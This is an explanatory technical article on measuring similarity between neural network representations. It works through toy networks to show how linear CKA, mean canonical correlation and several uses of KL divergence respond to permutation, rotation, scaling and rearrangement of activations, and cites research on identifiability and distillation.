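# Measuring alignment between neural representations with KL divergence, mutual information and distance correlation

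## What is compared when two networks' representations are compared?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Representational alignment, or representational similarity, is the degree to which the activations inside two networks agree when both receive the same inputs. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on it in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, where it has had half a dozen names. The paper distinguishes it from value alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act in line with human values. Two networks can have nearly identical activations without acting in line with human values, because they can share the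 same faults.

*Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter by the neuroscientist Alex Williams, reports that well over 30 scoring methods are in use. Three candidates come from general probability and statistics. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. Mutual information measures how much knowing one network's activations reduces uncertainty about the other's. Distance correlation measures how well the distances between inputs in one network match the distances between the same inputs in the other. With any score, a researcher has to decide which inputs to use and which differences between the two networks should count.

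### The activation table

To compare two layers, researchers feed the same n inputs to both networks and record the activation of every unit in the chosen layers. This gives each layer a table with n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per unit. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) calls this table the layer's representation. Image networks often arrange a layer's units in a grid, which can be flattened into one row per input to give the same format.

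Suppose four small networks each have a layer of two units, and each receives the same four pictures:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.4, 2.2 | 2, 4 |
| Dog | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | 2.0, 1.0 | 2, −4 |
| Car | −2, 1 | 1, −2 | −2.0, −1.0 | −2, 4 |
| Truck | −2, −1 | −1, −2 | −0.4, −2.2 | −2, −4 |

Each cell gives the activations of unit 1 and unit 2. In network A, unit 1 separates animals from vehicles, and unit 2 separates the smaller of each kind from the larger. A row represents one picture as a point in two-dimensional space, and a column lists one unit's responses to all the pictures. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses columns, and defines a layer as the space of all patterns that weighted sums of its columns can produce.

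Row i must belong to the same input in both tables. Inputs matched this way are called paired inputs, and the pairing is the only thing two separately trained networks have in common at the start. Which inputs go into the table also matters, sometimes more than the choice of score. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech with the measured acoustics of vowels in fifteen languages, using one row per vowel category. Changing which categories entered the table, while keeping their number fixed, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, while the effect under study was 0.0545. A better score cannot correct for this choice, because the researcher makes it before there is a table to score.

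### Why units do not line up by position

Network B is network A with its columns exchanged. The obvious comparison, of unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, misses this completely because both correlations are exactly zero.

Real networks have this freedom too. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Training from a different random start can therefore put the unit that does a given job in a different column. Williams, Kunz and colleagues use the same example in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* to rule out subtracting one table from the other, because the difference is almost never zero, even when the networks are the same except for the order of their units.

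Network C is A with the two axes rotated by about 53 degrees. Every distance between pictures is the same as in A, but no unit of C exactly matches any unit of A, and the closest pair has a correlation of 0.94. Searching for the best one-to-one matching of units would miss that the two layers have the same geometry.

Such rotations are possible in working language models, many of which have a normalisation step that rescales activations between layers. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) explains that in models with RMSNorm, a common version of this step, any rotation of the hidden axes leaves the outputs unchanged if the neighbouring weights change to compensate. With LayerNorm, another version, the rotation must also preserve the direction of the mean. Karasan tested a standard procedure that counts the components of a representation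 that stand out from noise. In one arm of the experiment, rotation changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 text passages, although the models computed the same function and the variances along the main directions of their activations were identical. The count could not be a property of the model because it depended on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Rotating a representation sometimes changes what matters about it. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". After a rotation, the axes would no longer have those meanings.

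### Four standards of sameness

An invariance of a score is a change to a representation that does not affect the score. Klabunde and colleagues say that a score should be invariant to exactly those changes under which one considers two representations equivalent. Arbitrary differences lower a score that has too few invariances, and a score with too many does not reflect real differences. The following table ranks the main candidate invariances, and each row also permits every change in the rows above it.

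| Permitted change | What survives it | Scores with this invariance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering the units | Every column, under a new number | Nearly all |
| Rotating or reflecting the axes, and scaling all activations by one factor | Angles between inputs, and distances up to that factor | Linear CKA, distance correlation |
| Any invertible linear map | The set of patterns that weighted sums of units can produce | Mean canonical correlation |
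| Any invertible map | Which inputs have different activations | Mutual information |

Most of these scores also stay the same when a constant is added to a column, usually because the calculation first subtracts each column's mean. Distance correlation, as usually defined, is not sensitive to overall scale, because a common factor appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels, although the survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists it as sensitive. KL divergence has no fixed place in the ranking because it compares probability distributions, and the differences it measures depend on which distributions a researcher derives from the networks.

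Network D is A with unit 2 stretched by a factor of four, a change the third row permits. Dividing unit 2 by four recovers A exactly, so a later layer could extract from D anything it could extract from A. The geometry has changed, though. The cat's distance from the dog grows from 2 in A to 8 in D, while its distance from the car stays at 4, so its nearest neighbour is now the car.

The last row permits far more transformations. Each toy network gives the four pictures different activations, as would a network that assigned them random numbers, so an invertible map connects the activation tables of any two such networks.

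### Two reference scores: CKA and mean canonical correlation

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) first computes the similarity between every pair of inputs within each network separately, instead of comparing units. The resulting n-by-n table is the representational similarity matrix. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, n, so layers of different widths can be compared. Because the matrix describes inputs in relation to each other, the order and direction of the representation space's axes don't affect it.

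Write X and Y for the two activation tables, with each column's mean subtracted. If the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their rows, the two similarity matrices are $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought CKA into the comparison of networks, give the linear version as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

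Here $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and, according to Williams's essay, has become the default in machine learning.

In network A, the cat's dot products with cat, dog, car and truck are 5, 3, −3 and −5. In network D they are 20, −12, 12 and −20. The other rows of each dot-product matrix contain the same numbers in a different order. Multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding the results gives 512. The product of the matrices' norms is 1,088, so CKA is 512/1,088, or 0.47. CKA is exactly 1 between A and B and between A and C.

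Mean canonical correlation keeps the units but lets each network mix them freely. It looks for the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, then for the next best pair uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. If the narrower layer has p units, this yields p correlations $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_p$, and the score is their average:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i .$$

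The $\rho_i$ can be computed in one step as the singular values of $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$, where the $\Sigma$ matrices hold the covariances within and between the two layers. Raghu and colleagues used this average to compare networks, after discarding directions with little variance. The average equals 1 for every pair in the toy example, including A and D.

The gap between 0.47 and 1 comes from how the two scores weight directions. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote both scores in terms of each layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. CKA weights each match between components by the variance they carry, whereas canonical correlation counts a direction with almost no variance as much as the dominant one. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018)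 regard this as a defect of the plain average of canonical correlations. Networks do not use all the directions available in a layer, so the average mixes the shared signal with noise and is typically too low.

### The dispute over linear maps

Raghu and colleagues would count A and D as the same, because the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues concede that such a map does not appear to change how the network operates, but they still reject invariance to such maps for several reasons.

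If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any score that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps provably gives the same result for every full-rank representation, because some invertible map turns any one of them into any other. If each network in the toy case had three units instead of two, almost any two tables, even of random numbers, would have a mean canonical correlation of 1, because three centred columns would span every pattern that four inputs allow. Some image networks have layers with more units than their training set has examples, so no realistic number of inputs would avoid this problem.

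Another reason is that training depends on scale, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along directions of large variance. If the starting weights favour no direction, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training paths, but an arbitrary linear map does. Scale also seems to carry information, since networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, and methods such as image style transfer rely on distances between activations.

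Kornblith and colleagues supported the argument with a test. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts, then checked how often the layer that scored as most similar in another copy was the one at the same depth. This happened 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and 1.4% of the time with mean canonical correlation, which is worse than guessing. The result is strong evidence against using the plain average of the correlations for this kind of network, but weaker evidence about the invariance itself. On Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, every score they tried did better than chance, and a variant of canonical correlation was among the best. All layers of those Transformers had the same width, which suggests that unequal widths caused part of the earlier failure.

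The case for linear maps has meanwhile acquired a theorem of its own, from the study of identifiability, which asks what a model's outputs determine about its insides. Roeder and colleagues consider networks that end in the usual way: a final representation f(x) with M numbers, a vector g(y) for every possible output y, and a probability for y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs a and b must then agree, so

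$$(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x)=(g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x).$$

Stacking the equations for M such pairs of outputs, chosen so that their difference vectors are linearly independent, and inverting the matrix on the left gives f(x) = A f′(x) for one fixed matrix A. If the second network's difference vectors are also linearly independent, A is invertible, but it need not be a rotation. The derivation needs at least M + 1 possible outputs, and language models have many more. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, while its representations have dimensions in the thousands. They conclude that a score should stay the same under exactly those changes that leave the model's output probabilities unchanged.

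Several papers from 2026 show that a stricter score can differ between networks that compute the same function. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes an experiment that applied an invertible linear map to a network's hidden layer and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, and the network's raw output scores changed by at most 0.000015, but the cosine similarities between the inputs' hidden representations changed substantially. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function. In the toy example, stretching unit 2 of network D without limit would lower its CKA with A toward 0.24, and this limit would be lower if the stretched direction held less of A's variance. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*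 (2026) shows that when the inputs have symmetries, there are families of functionally equivalent representations that are not rotations of one another and have different similarity matrices.

Researchers still disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) follows Kornblith and colleagues in requiring invariance to rotation, translation and uniform scaling but not to arbitrary linear maps. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) say that linear invariance suits the identifiability perspective, but they do not claim it is right in general. Khaous and Wisniewski attribute the continuing disagreement to the lack of any outside standard for what a good similarity score would be.

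Specifying which layer is being compared resolves part of the disagreement. The identifiability theorem covers only the last representation before the output probabilities, where it is hard to dispute. Deeper inside a language model with RMSNorm, the freedom Karasan describes consists of rotations, which fits the stricter standard much better. The remaining disagreement is about whether the purpose is to compare what a later layer could extract or how the network has arranged its inputs. Permissiveness also has a practical drawback. Williams, Kunz and colleagues found that, on image networks, scores permitting more changes needed more inputs to reach a stable value.

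### Similar insides and similar outputs

Representational similarity concerns the layers between input and output, while functional similarity is agreement between two networks' outputs. Functional similarity is much easier to define because each output column has a fixed meaning, such as the score for "dog" in column 3 of both networks. Invariances are therefore unnecessary and even harmful. Klabunde and colleagues observe that a score that ignores column order would be perfect for two classifiers that put all their confidence in different classes.

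If two networks give different outputs for the same inputs, their representations differ at some layer or their final readouts differ. But networks with identical outputs can still have different representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps.

### What a score tells an interpretability researcher

Interpretability researchers study what networks compute internally, often one network at a time. They would like to know whether a finding about one network carries over to a network with a different random start, a later version, or a smaller model trained to imitate the original. This needs checking because, in experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, small networks trained to match a larger one's output probabilities could lose concepts that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations)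 could read from the larger network.

The right score depends on which finding one wants to carry over to the second network. A claim about a single unit carries over if the second network has the same units in another order, but generally not if its axes are rotated. A linear probe still works after any invertible linear map if its weights are transformed to compensate. A claim about which inputs lie close together needs a stricter standard, that the representations differ only by rotation and uniform scaling. For example, the mean canonical correlation of 1 between networks A and D suggests that if a weighted sum of units separates animals from vehicles in A, another weighted sum does so in D. For a researcher who found in A that the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the CKA of 0.47 is more useful, because it warns that this may not hold in D.

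## What can KL divergence compare in two networks?

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes. If P gives an outcome y the probability p(y), and Q gives it q(y), the divergence of P from Q is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

For continuous quantities, an integral over probability densities replaces the sum. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero only if P and Q are equal, and it has no upper limit.

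Suppose two image classifiers receive the same picture. One gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 (P), and the other gives each 0.5 (Q). Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is 0.51 nats, because the weights now come from Q. If Q gave "dog" a probability of zero, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ would be infinite, because the probability of "dog" under P is above zero.

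The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both complications by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), which it reaches when P and Q have no outcome in common. For the two classifiers, it is 0.10 nats.

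A row of activations is not a probability distribution. The cat's row is (2, 1) in network A and (1, 2) in network B, and other rows contain negative numbers. A softmax, which exponentiates the numbers and divides each result by the total of the results, would turn each row into probabilities. But the outcomes would be "unit 1" and "unit 2", which mean different things in the two networks. KL divergence between the softmaxed rows of A and B averages 1.59 nats over the four pictures, even though B is A with its units swapped.

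To compare two networks with KL divergence, researchers first have to derive suitable probability distributions from them. They have used output probabilities, densities fitted to activations, probabilities built from similarities between inputs, and the response distributions of networks whose activity is partly random.

### Output probabilities

A classifier's output for one input is already a distribution over class labels, and a language model's is a distribution over possible next tokens. KL divergence can compare two networks' outputs directly if the networks have the same labels or the same token vocabulary. It can't directly compare two language models that split text into different tokens.

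Klabunde and colleagues report that KL divergence is common in distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a larger one, while researchers who only want to assess similarity often average the Jensen–Shannon divergence over all inputs. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) compute this average both over all inputs and over only those that both systems get wrong. The restriction matters because two accurate classifiers must agree on most inputs, even if they work very differently.

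The same paper also applies the Jensen–Shannon divergence to error patterns. For each true class, it counts how often a system chooses each wrong label and turns the counts into a distribution. This distinguishes a system that mistakes bears for cats from an equally accurate one that mistakes bears for books. The comparison needs only each system's table of true and predicted classes, so it can include older systems whose individual answers are lost. However, it ignores which inputs caused the errors, so two systems that each mistake ten bears for cats get a perfect score even if they fail on different bears. The published formula also weights each class by its raw number of errors, so with the same error rates and patterns, a larger test set gives two dissimilar systems a lower similarity score.

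Xu and colleagues treat a system's output confidences as part of its internal representations. Klabunde and colleagues' terminology classes them as outputs, so agreement between them is functional similarity. This agreement does not show that the layers before the output also agree, because Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two networks' outputs can tend to zero while their representations stay dissimilar.

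### Densities fitted to activations

Another approach treats the n rows of an activation table as a sample of points from some distribution over activation space. The researcher fits a density to each network's points and calculates the KL divergence between the two densities. A Gaussian is convenient because it needs only a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. For d units, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, give the formula

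$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal N_1\|\mathcal N_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2^{-1})-d+\delta^\top\Sigma_2^{-1}\delta+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_2}{\det\Sigma_1}\Big).$$

Here δ is the difference between the two means. The trace compares the spreads of the two clouds of points direction by direction, the term with δ measures how far apart their centres are relative to the spread of the second cloud, and the logarithm compares their volumes. The formula assumes that both clouds are roughly Gaussian and that both covariance matrices are invertible. It also assumes that the two layers have the same number of units and that unit j represents the same thing in both.

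That last assumption holds when both clouds come from the same layer of one network. *Understanding the Distributions of Aggregation Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), for example, fits Gaussians to a single network's outputs for two classes of input and calculates the KL divergence between them. *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) compares different layers of one network, modelling each layer as a Gaussian with uncorrelated units. That comparison is harder to justify, because the order of a hidden layer's units is arbitrary and determines which variances the formula compares.

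Between separately trained networks the assumption generally fails, as networks A and B illustrate. In A, unit 1 has variance 4, unit 2 has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so the fitted Gaussian has covariance diag(4, 1). The Gaussian for B has covariance diag(1, 4). A 90-degree rotation turns one into the other exactly. Both determinants are 4 and both means are zero, so only the trace and the −d remain:

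$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac41+\tfrac14-2\Big)=1.125\ \text{nats}.$$

For a rotation by any angle θ, the same calculation gives 1.125 sin²θ, which is 0.72 nats for network C. The problem gets worse as the variances become more uneven. If they were 100 and 1, a 90-degree rotation alone would produce 49 nats. KL divergence stays the same when the same invertible map acts on both distributions, a fact that Zhang and colleagues use in their proofs, but here the rotation acts on only one network.

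The asymmetry of KL divergence adds to the difficulty. Network D has covariance diag(4, 16), and the divergence is 0.92 nats from A to D but 6.11 from D to A. D is therefore closer to A than B is in one direction and much further away in the other. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the divergence between two Gaussians in one direction, given its value in the other, that holds in any number of dimensions. A and D reach this limit, so no pair with a divergence of 0.92 in one direction can exceed 6.11 in the other. The asymmetry nearly disappears for small values. If the divergence is ε one way, the reverse is at most about $\varepsilon+2\varepsilon^{1.5}$.

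The density version can also make the opposite error and give a perfect score to networks that group the inputs differently. If we swap the rows for the dog and the truck in network A, unit 1, which separated animals from vehicles, now groups the cat with the truck. The set of four points hasn't changed, so its mean and covariance are the same and the KL divergence from the original is exactly zero. Linear CKA, which depends on which row belongs to which input, falls from 1 to 0.06.

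A more flexible density would not help, because any density fitted to an unordered set of points ignores which input produced each point. Only the joint distribution of the two networks' activations captures which activations came from the same input. Mutual information, itself a KL divergence, is computed from this joint distribution.

Rotating one cloud to minimise the divergence would remove the false difference between A and B. For Gaussians centred on zero, however, the minimum depends only on the variances along each cloud's main directions, so any two networks with the same variances would score zero. If the researcher allowed any invertible linear map instead of only rotations, every pair would score zero, because such a map can turn any centred Gaussian with an invertible covariance into any other.

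### When units outnumber inputs

The Gaussian formula also needs far more inputs than many comparisons use. After centring, the activations for n inputs span at most n − 1 directions. If a layer has n units or more, the estimated variance is therefore zero in at least one direction, so the covariance matrix has zero determinant and no inverse. The fitted Gaussian then lies in a lower-dimensional subspace. If two such Gaussians lie in different subspaces, each assigns zero probability to the other's subspace, and the divergence between them is infinite, however similar the networks are. In the toy example, adding two units to each network would be enough to cause this.

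With only somewhat more inputs than units, the formula can be computed, but the result is unreliable. A covariance matrix for 500 units has 125,250 separate entries to estimate, and estimates of the smallest variances tend to be too low. Inverting the matrix magnifies that error. For Gaussian data, the inverse of the sample covariance is too large on average by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2), where n is the number of inputs and d the number of units. Suppose a researcher draws two independent sets of 1,000 inputs from the same distribution, feeds both to the same 500-unit layer, and fits a Gaussian to each set of activations. The true divergence is zero, but the factor is about 2, so the expected estimate is roughly 250 nats. In *Understanding the Distributions of Aggregation Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, even a slight underestimate of the variances made the predicted KL values too high.

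One common remedy, shrinkage, blends the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, usually a multiple of the identity, so that an inverse always exists. In *A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity*, Ye and Wei (2026) describe one version, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, as a robust and efficient estimator for distances that depend only on means and covariances. When inputs are scarce, the result depends heavily on the simpler matrix. The other common remedy is to ignore correlations between units, as *Towards quantifying information flows* does, which leaves only one variance per unit to estimate. This makes the result depend even more on the choice of axes. For networks A and C, it would change the divergence from 0.72 to 0.34 nats, because C's two units are correlated. Neither remedy restores the pairing between rows and inputs.

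### Probabilities built from similarities between inputs

KL divergence requires two distributions over the same outcomes. If each input to one network is matched with an input to the other, both networks' distributions can be defined over the matched inputs, or over pairs of them, instead of over activations.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, use this idea in AligNet, a method for training image networks to organise pictures more as people do. It is based on a task from psychology in which a person sees three images and picks the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. For images i, j and k, the method takes the three pairwise similarities in a teacher network's representation and applies a softmax:

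$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)+\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)+\exp(S_{jk}/\tau)},$$

with $p_{ik}$ and $p_{jk}$ defined in the same way. Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of images i and j, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the largest similarity dominates. The student network, with its own similarities and its own temperature, gives a second distribution q over the same three pairs. The loss is the KL divergence from teacher to student, averaged over the B triplets in a training batch:

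$$\mathcal L=\frac1B\sum_{s=1}^{B}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_s\,\|\,q_s).$$

With dot products as similarities, toy network A gives 3 for cat and dog, −3 for cat and car, and −5 for dog and car. At a temperature of 4, the pairs' probabilities are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, so the car is the likely odd one out. Networks B and C have the same dot products as A, so their probabilities are also the same and their KL divergence from A is zero. In D the dot products are −12, 12 and −20, which makes the dog the odd one out. The next table compares each network with A as the teacher, at a temperature of 4. All four triplets give the same divergence because the example is symmetric.

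| Compared with network A | Linear CKA | KL of fitted Gaussians, nats | KL over triplets, nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B: units exchanged | 1 | 1.125 | 0 |
| C: axes rotated | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| D: unit 2 stretched fourfold | 0.47 | 0.92 | 4.46 |
| A with the dog and truck rows exchanged | 0.06 | 0 | 1.27 |

The triplet version gives zero for a pure rotation and detects the exchanged rows, so it avoids both failures of the density version. It works for layers of different widths and doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix. Its values are finite because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero.

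The size of the result still depends on the temperatures. D's divergence from A is 4.46 nats when D's temperature is 4 and 0.86 nats when it is 16, although neither representation has changed. No positive temperature brings the divergence to zero, because A and D rank the pairs differently. The AligNet researchers search a grid of values for the teacher's and student's temperatures. That is reasonable in training, where the aim is a good student, but in measurement two KL values are comparable only if the temperatures were fixed beforehand.

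The loss also depends on which triplets researchers sample, and they have to sample because a thousand images form about 166 million triplets. AligNet groups images into clusters and draws two images from one cluster and one from another. These triplets mostly test broad distinctions, such as animals against vehicles. Two networks could have a low loss on them and still arrange the images within each cluster differently.

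Muttenthaler and colleagues also use KL divergence earlier in the method, to fit the teacher. The teacher is an existing image network whose representation they adjust with a linear map and a constant shift, fitted to human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects. They estimate a probability for each pair in a triplet and minimise the KL divergence from those probabilities to the teacher's, rather than rewarding only the pair that a person chose. The network therefore learns to be uncertain about triplets on which people are split.

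Training with the triplet loss made the networks agree with human judgments much more often. The researchers collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. On triplets of broadly different objects, the original networks matched the majority human choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. Individual people matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. Networks that had learned from different objectives also became more similar to one another. Some of this improvement is expected because the training task closely resembles the test. Stronger evidence comes from classifying images from one labelled example per class, where accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. These results are good evidence that the loss can pass similarity structure from one network to another. They do not show how well the same quantity would work as a score for networks that were not trained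 to agree, because the paper measures success by odd-one-out accuracy, rank correlations and classification accuracy.

### Networks with random activity

Some networks respond differently each time they receive the same input. Variational autoencoders, which learn to encode data as distributions, do this by design, as do networks that randomly switch off units while running. Biological neurons also do this and are even noisier. Each input then has its own distribution over activations, so KL divergence can compare responses to a single input without first pooling responses to different inputs.

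When KL divergence compares one system's responses to two inputs, the units are automatically the same. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) fits a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, to the spikes recorded from living neurons by each electrode under two stimuli. If the average counts are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the KL divergence is $\lambda_1\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_2)+\lambda_2-\lambda_1$. For example, averages of 3 and 1 give 1.30 nats. The paper reports results only for the 7,613 electrodes with finite values. The divergence is infinite for an electrode that responds to the first stimulus but never to the second, so excluding infinite values can remove some of the most selective electrodes.

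Ye and Wei measure how far apart a neural population's responses to two stimuli are with the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the two KL directions. Their framework uses flow matching to learn a flow that turns random noise into the observed responses, and restricting the flow limits what the fitted distributions can capture. If the flow can only shift the noise, the Jeffreys divergence equals the squared Euclidean distance between the average responses. If it can also stretch and rotate the noise, the divergence takes its Gaussian form, which compares means and covariances. An unrestricted flow can capture other features, such as responses that fall into two separate clusters. On simulated Gaussian data with five conditions, flow matching was no more accurate than specialised estimators, so it is useful mainly for more complicated distributions and for stimuli that vary continuously.

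Computing the KL divergence between a network's responses to each pair of stimuli gives a representational similarity matrix. Researchers can compare the matrices of two networks without matching their units, because each KL divergence compares responses within a single network.

Comparing the two networks' responses to the same input directly is harder, because the units again need matching. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, solve this by searching for the single rotation T that best matches the two networks over all inputs:

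$$d(F_1,F_2)=\min_{T}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{z}\big[\mathcal D^2\big(F_1(\cdot\,|\,z),\;T F_2(\cdot\,|\,z)\big)\big]}.$$

$F_1(\cdot|z)$ is the first network's response distribution for input z, $TF_2(\cdot|z)$ is the second network's distribution after rotation, and $\mathcal D$ is a distance between distributions. Each term compares responses to the same input, which preserves the pairing.

Duong and colleagues do not use KL divergence for $\mathcal D$ because it grows without bound as the noise shrinks, even if the gap between the mean responses stays fixed. For two Gaussian responses with the same variance σ² in every direction and means a distance r apart, the KL divergence is r²/(2σ²). A gap of 0.1 gives 0.005 nats when σ is 1 and 50 nats when σ is 0.01. In a network without noise, each response is a single point, and any gap makes the divergence infinite. They instead use the Wasserstein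 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and the related energy distance. When the noise vanishes, the Wasserstein distance becomes the ordinary distance between the two points. The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions, so they approximate each response as Gaussian when they use it, an assumption the energy distance does not require.

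They tested the method on 99 artificial networks with two units and five inputs. The networks had the same average responses, apart from a random rotation, and differed only in the size and correlation of their noise. CKA and other scores based on average responses could not recover these differences, whereas the new distance arranged the networks in the correct grid. A version that used only the noise covariances failed because a 90-degree rotation can turn positively correlated noise into negatively correlated noise. This hides a real difference, unlike the rotation between networks A and B, which created a false one. Including the average responses solved the problem because they limit which rotations can match the two networks.

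## Do networks with nearly the same outputs have similar representations?

If two networks have exactly the same output probabilities, then by the identifiability theorem of Roeder and colleagues their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible matrix A, so that f(x) = A f′(x). Nielsen and colleagues also give the matching relation for the output vectors g(y). For any two outputs a and b,

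$$g(a)-g(b)=A^{-\top}\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big).$$

The two matrices cancel in the dot product f(x)·g(y), so the probabilities stay the same. The theorem requires the representations to span all M dimensions of the last layer as the input varies, and the differences between output vectors must span them too. It doesn't restrict the earlier layers, so the two networks can differ in depth and architecture.

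Separately trained networks almost never output identical probabilities, and neither do a large network and a small one trained to imitate it. The theorem is useful for such pairs only if networks with nearly equal probabilities also have nearly matching representations. Whether they do depends on how we measure the difference between the probabilities, and KL divergence is a poor choice.

### How KL divergence can vanish while the representations stay different

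Suppose a network represents pictures as points in a plane. Its output vectors for cat, dog, car and truck point right, up, left and down, and all have length r. Each picture's representation has length 1 and points the same way as the output vector for its label. A second network is identical except that the directions for car and truck are swapped, so the output vector for car and the representations of car pictures point down, and those for truck point left.

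Every picture still lines up with its own label, so both networks give the correct label the same probability. They disagree only about the unlikely labels. For a cat picture, the first network's logits for cat, dog, car and truck are r, 0, −r and 0, and the second network's are r, 0, 0 and −r. The KL divergence is the same for all four kinds of picture:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{r\,(1-e^{-r})}{e^{r}+2+e^{-r}}.$$

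This is 0.13 nats when r is 3 and 0.0005 nats when r is 10. The representations do not depend on r. Their mean canonical correlation is always 0.5, because the direction that separates animals from vehicles matches perfectly and the other direction has a correlation of zero. No linear map turns one layer's representations into the other's, because a linear map that keeps cat and dog fixed keeps the whole plane fixed, so it cannot exchange car and truck.

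Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that two networks can have nearly the same outputs but dissimilar representations whenever the last layer has M ≥ 2 dimensions and there are at least M + 1 labels. In the first network, every label's output vector has length r, and each input's representation is closer in angle to one output vector than to any other. The second network assigns the same vectors to different labels and moves each cluster of representations with its label, preserving each representation's length and its angle to its own label's vector. As r grows, both networks give the same label a probability approaching 1 for each input. The probability of each other label shrinks exponentially with r, while the log ratio between the two networks' probabilities for that label grows at most in proportion to r. The product of the probability and the log ratio therefore tends to zero, and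 so does the KL divergence.

The proof rules out a linear map by taking two sequences of inputs, one from each of two neighbouring clusters, whose representations approach the same point on the boundary between the clusters. The rearrangement rotates one sequence's representations by 90 degrees and leaves the other's in place. Points that were arbitrarily close are now far apart, so no continuous map, and hence no linear one, can turn the first representation into the second.

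By rearranging more labels, the researchers simulated a pair of networks with almost no linear relation between their representations:

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
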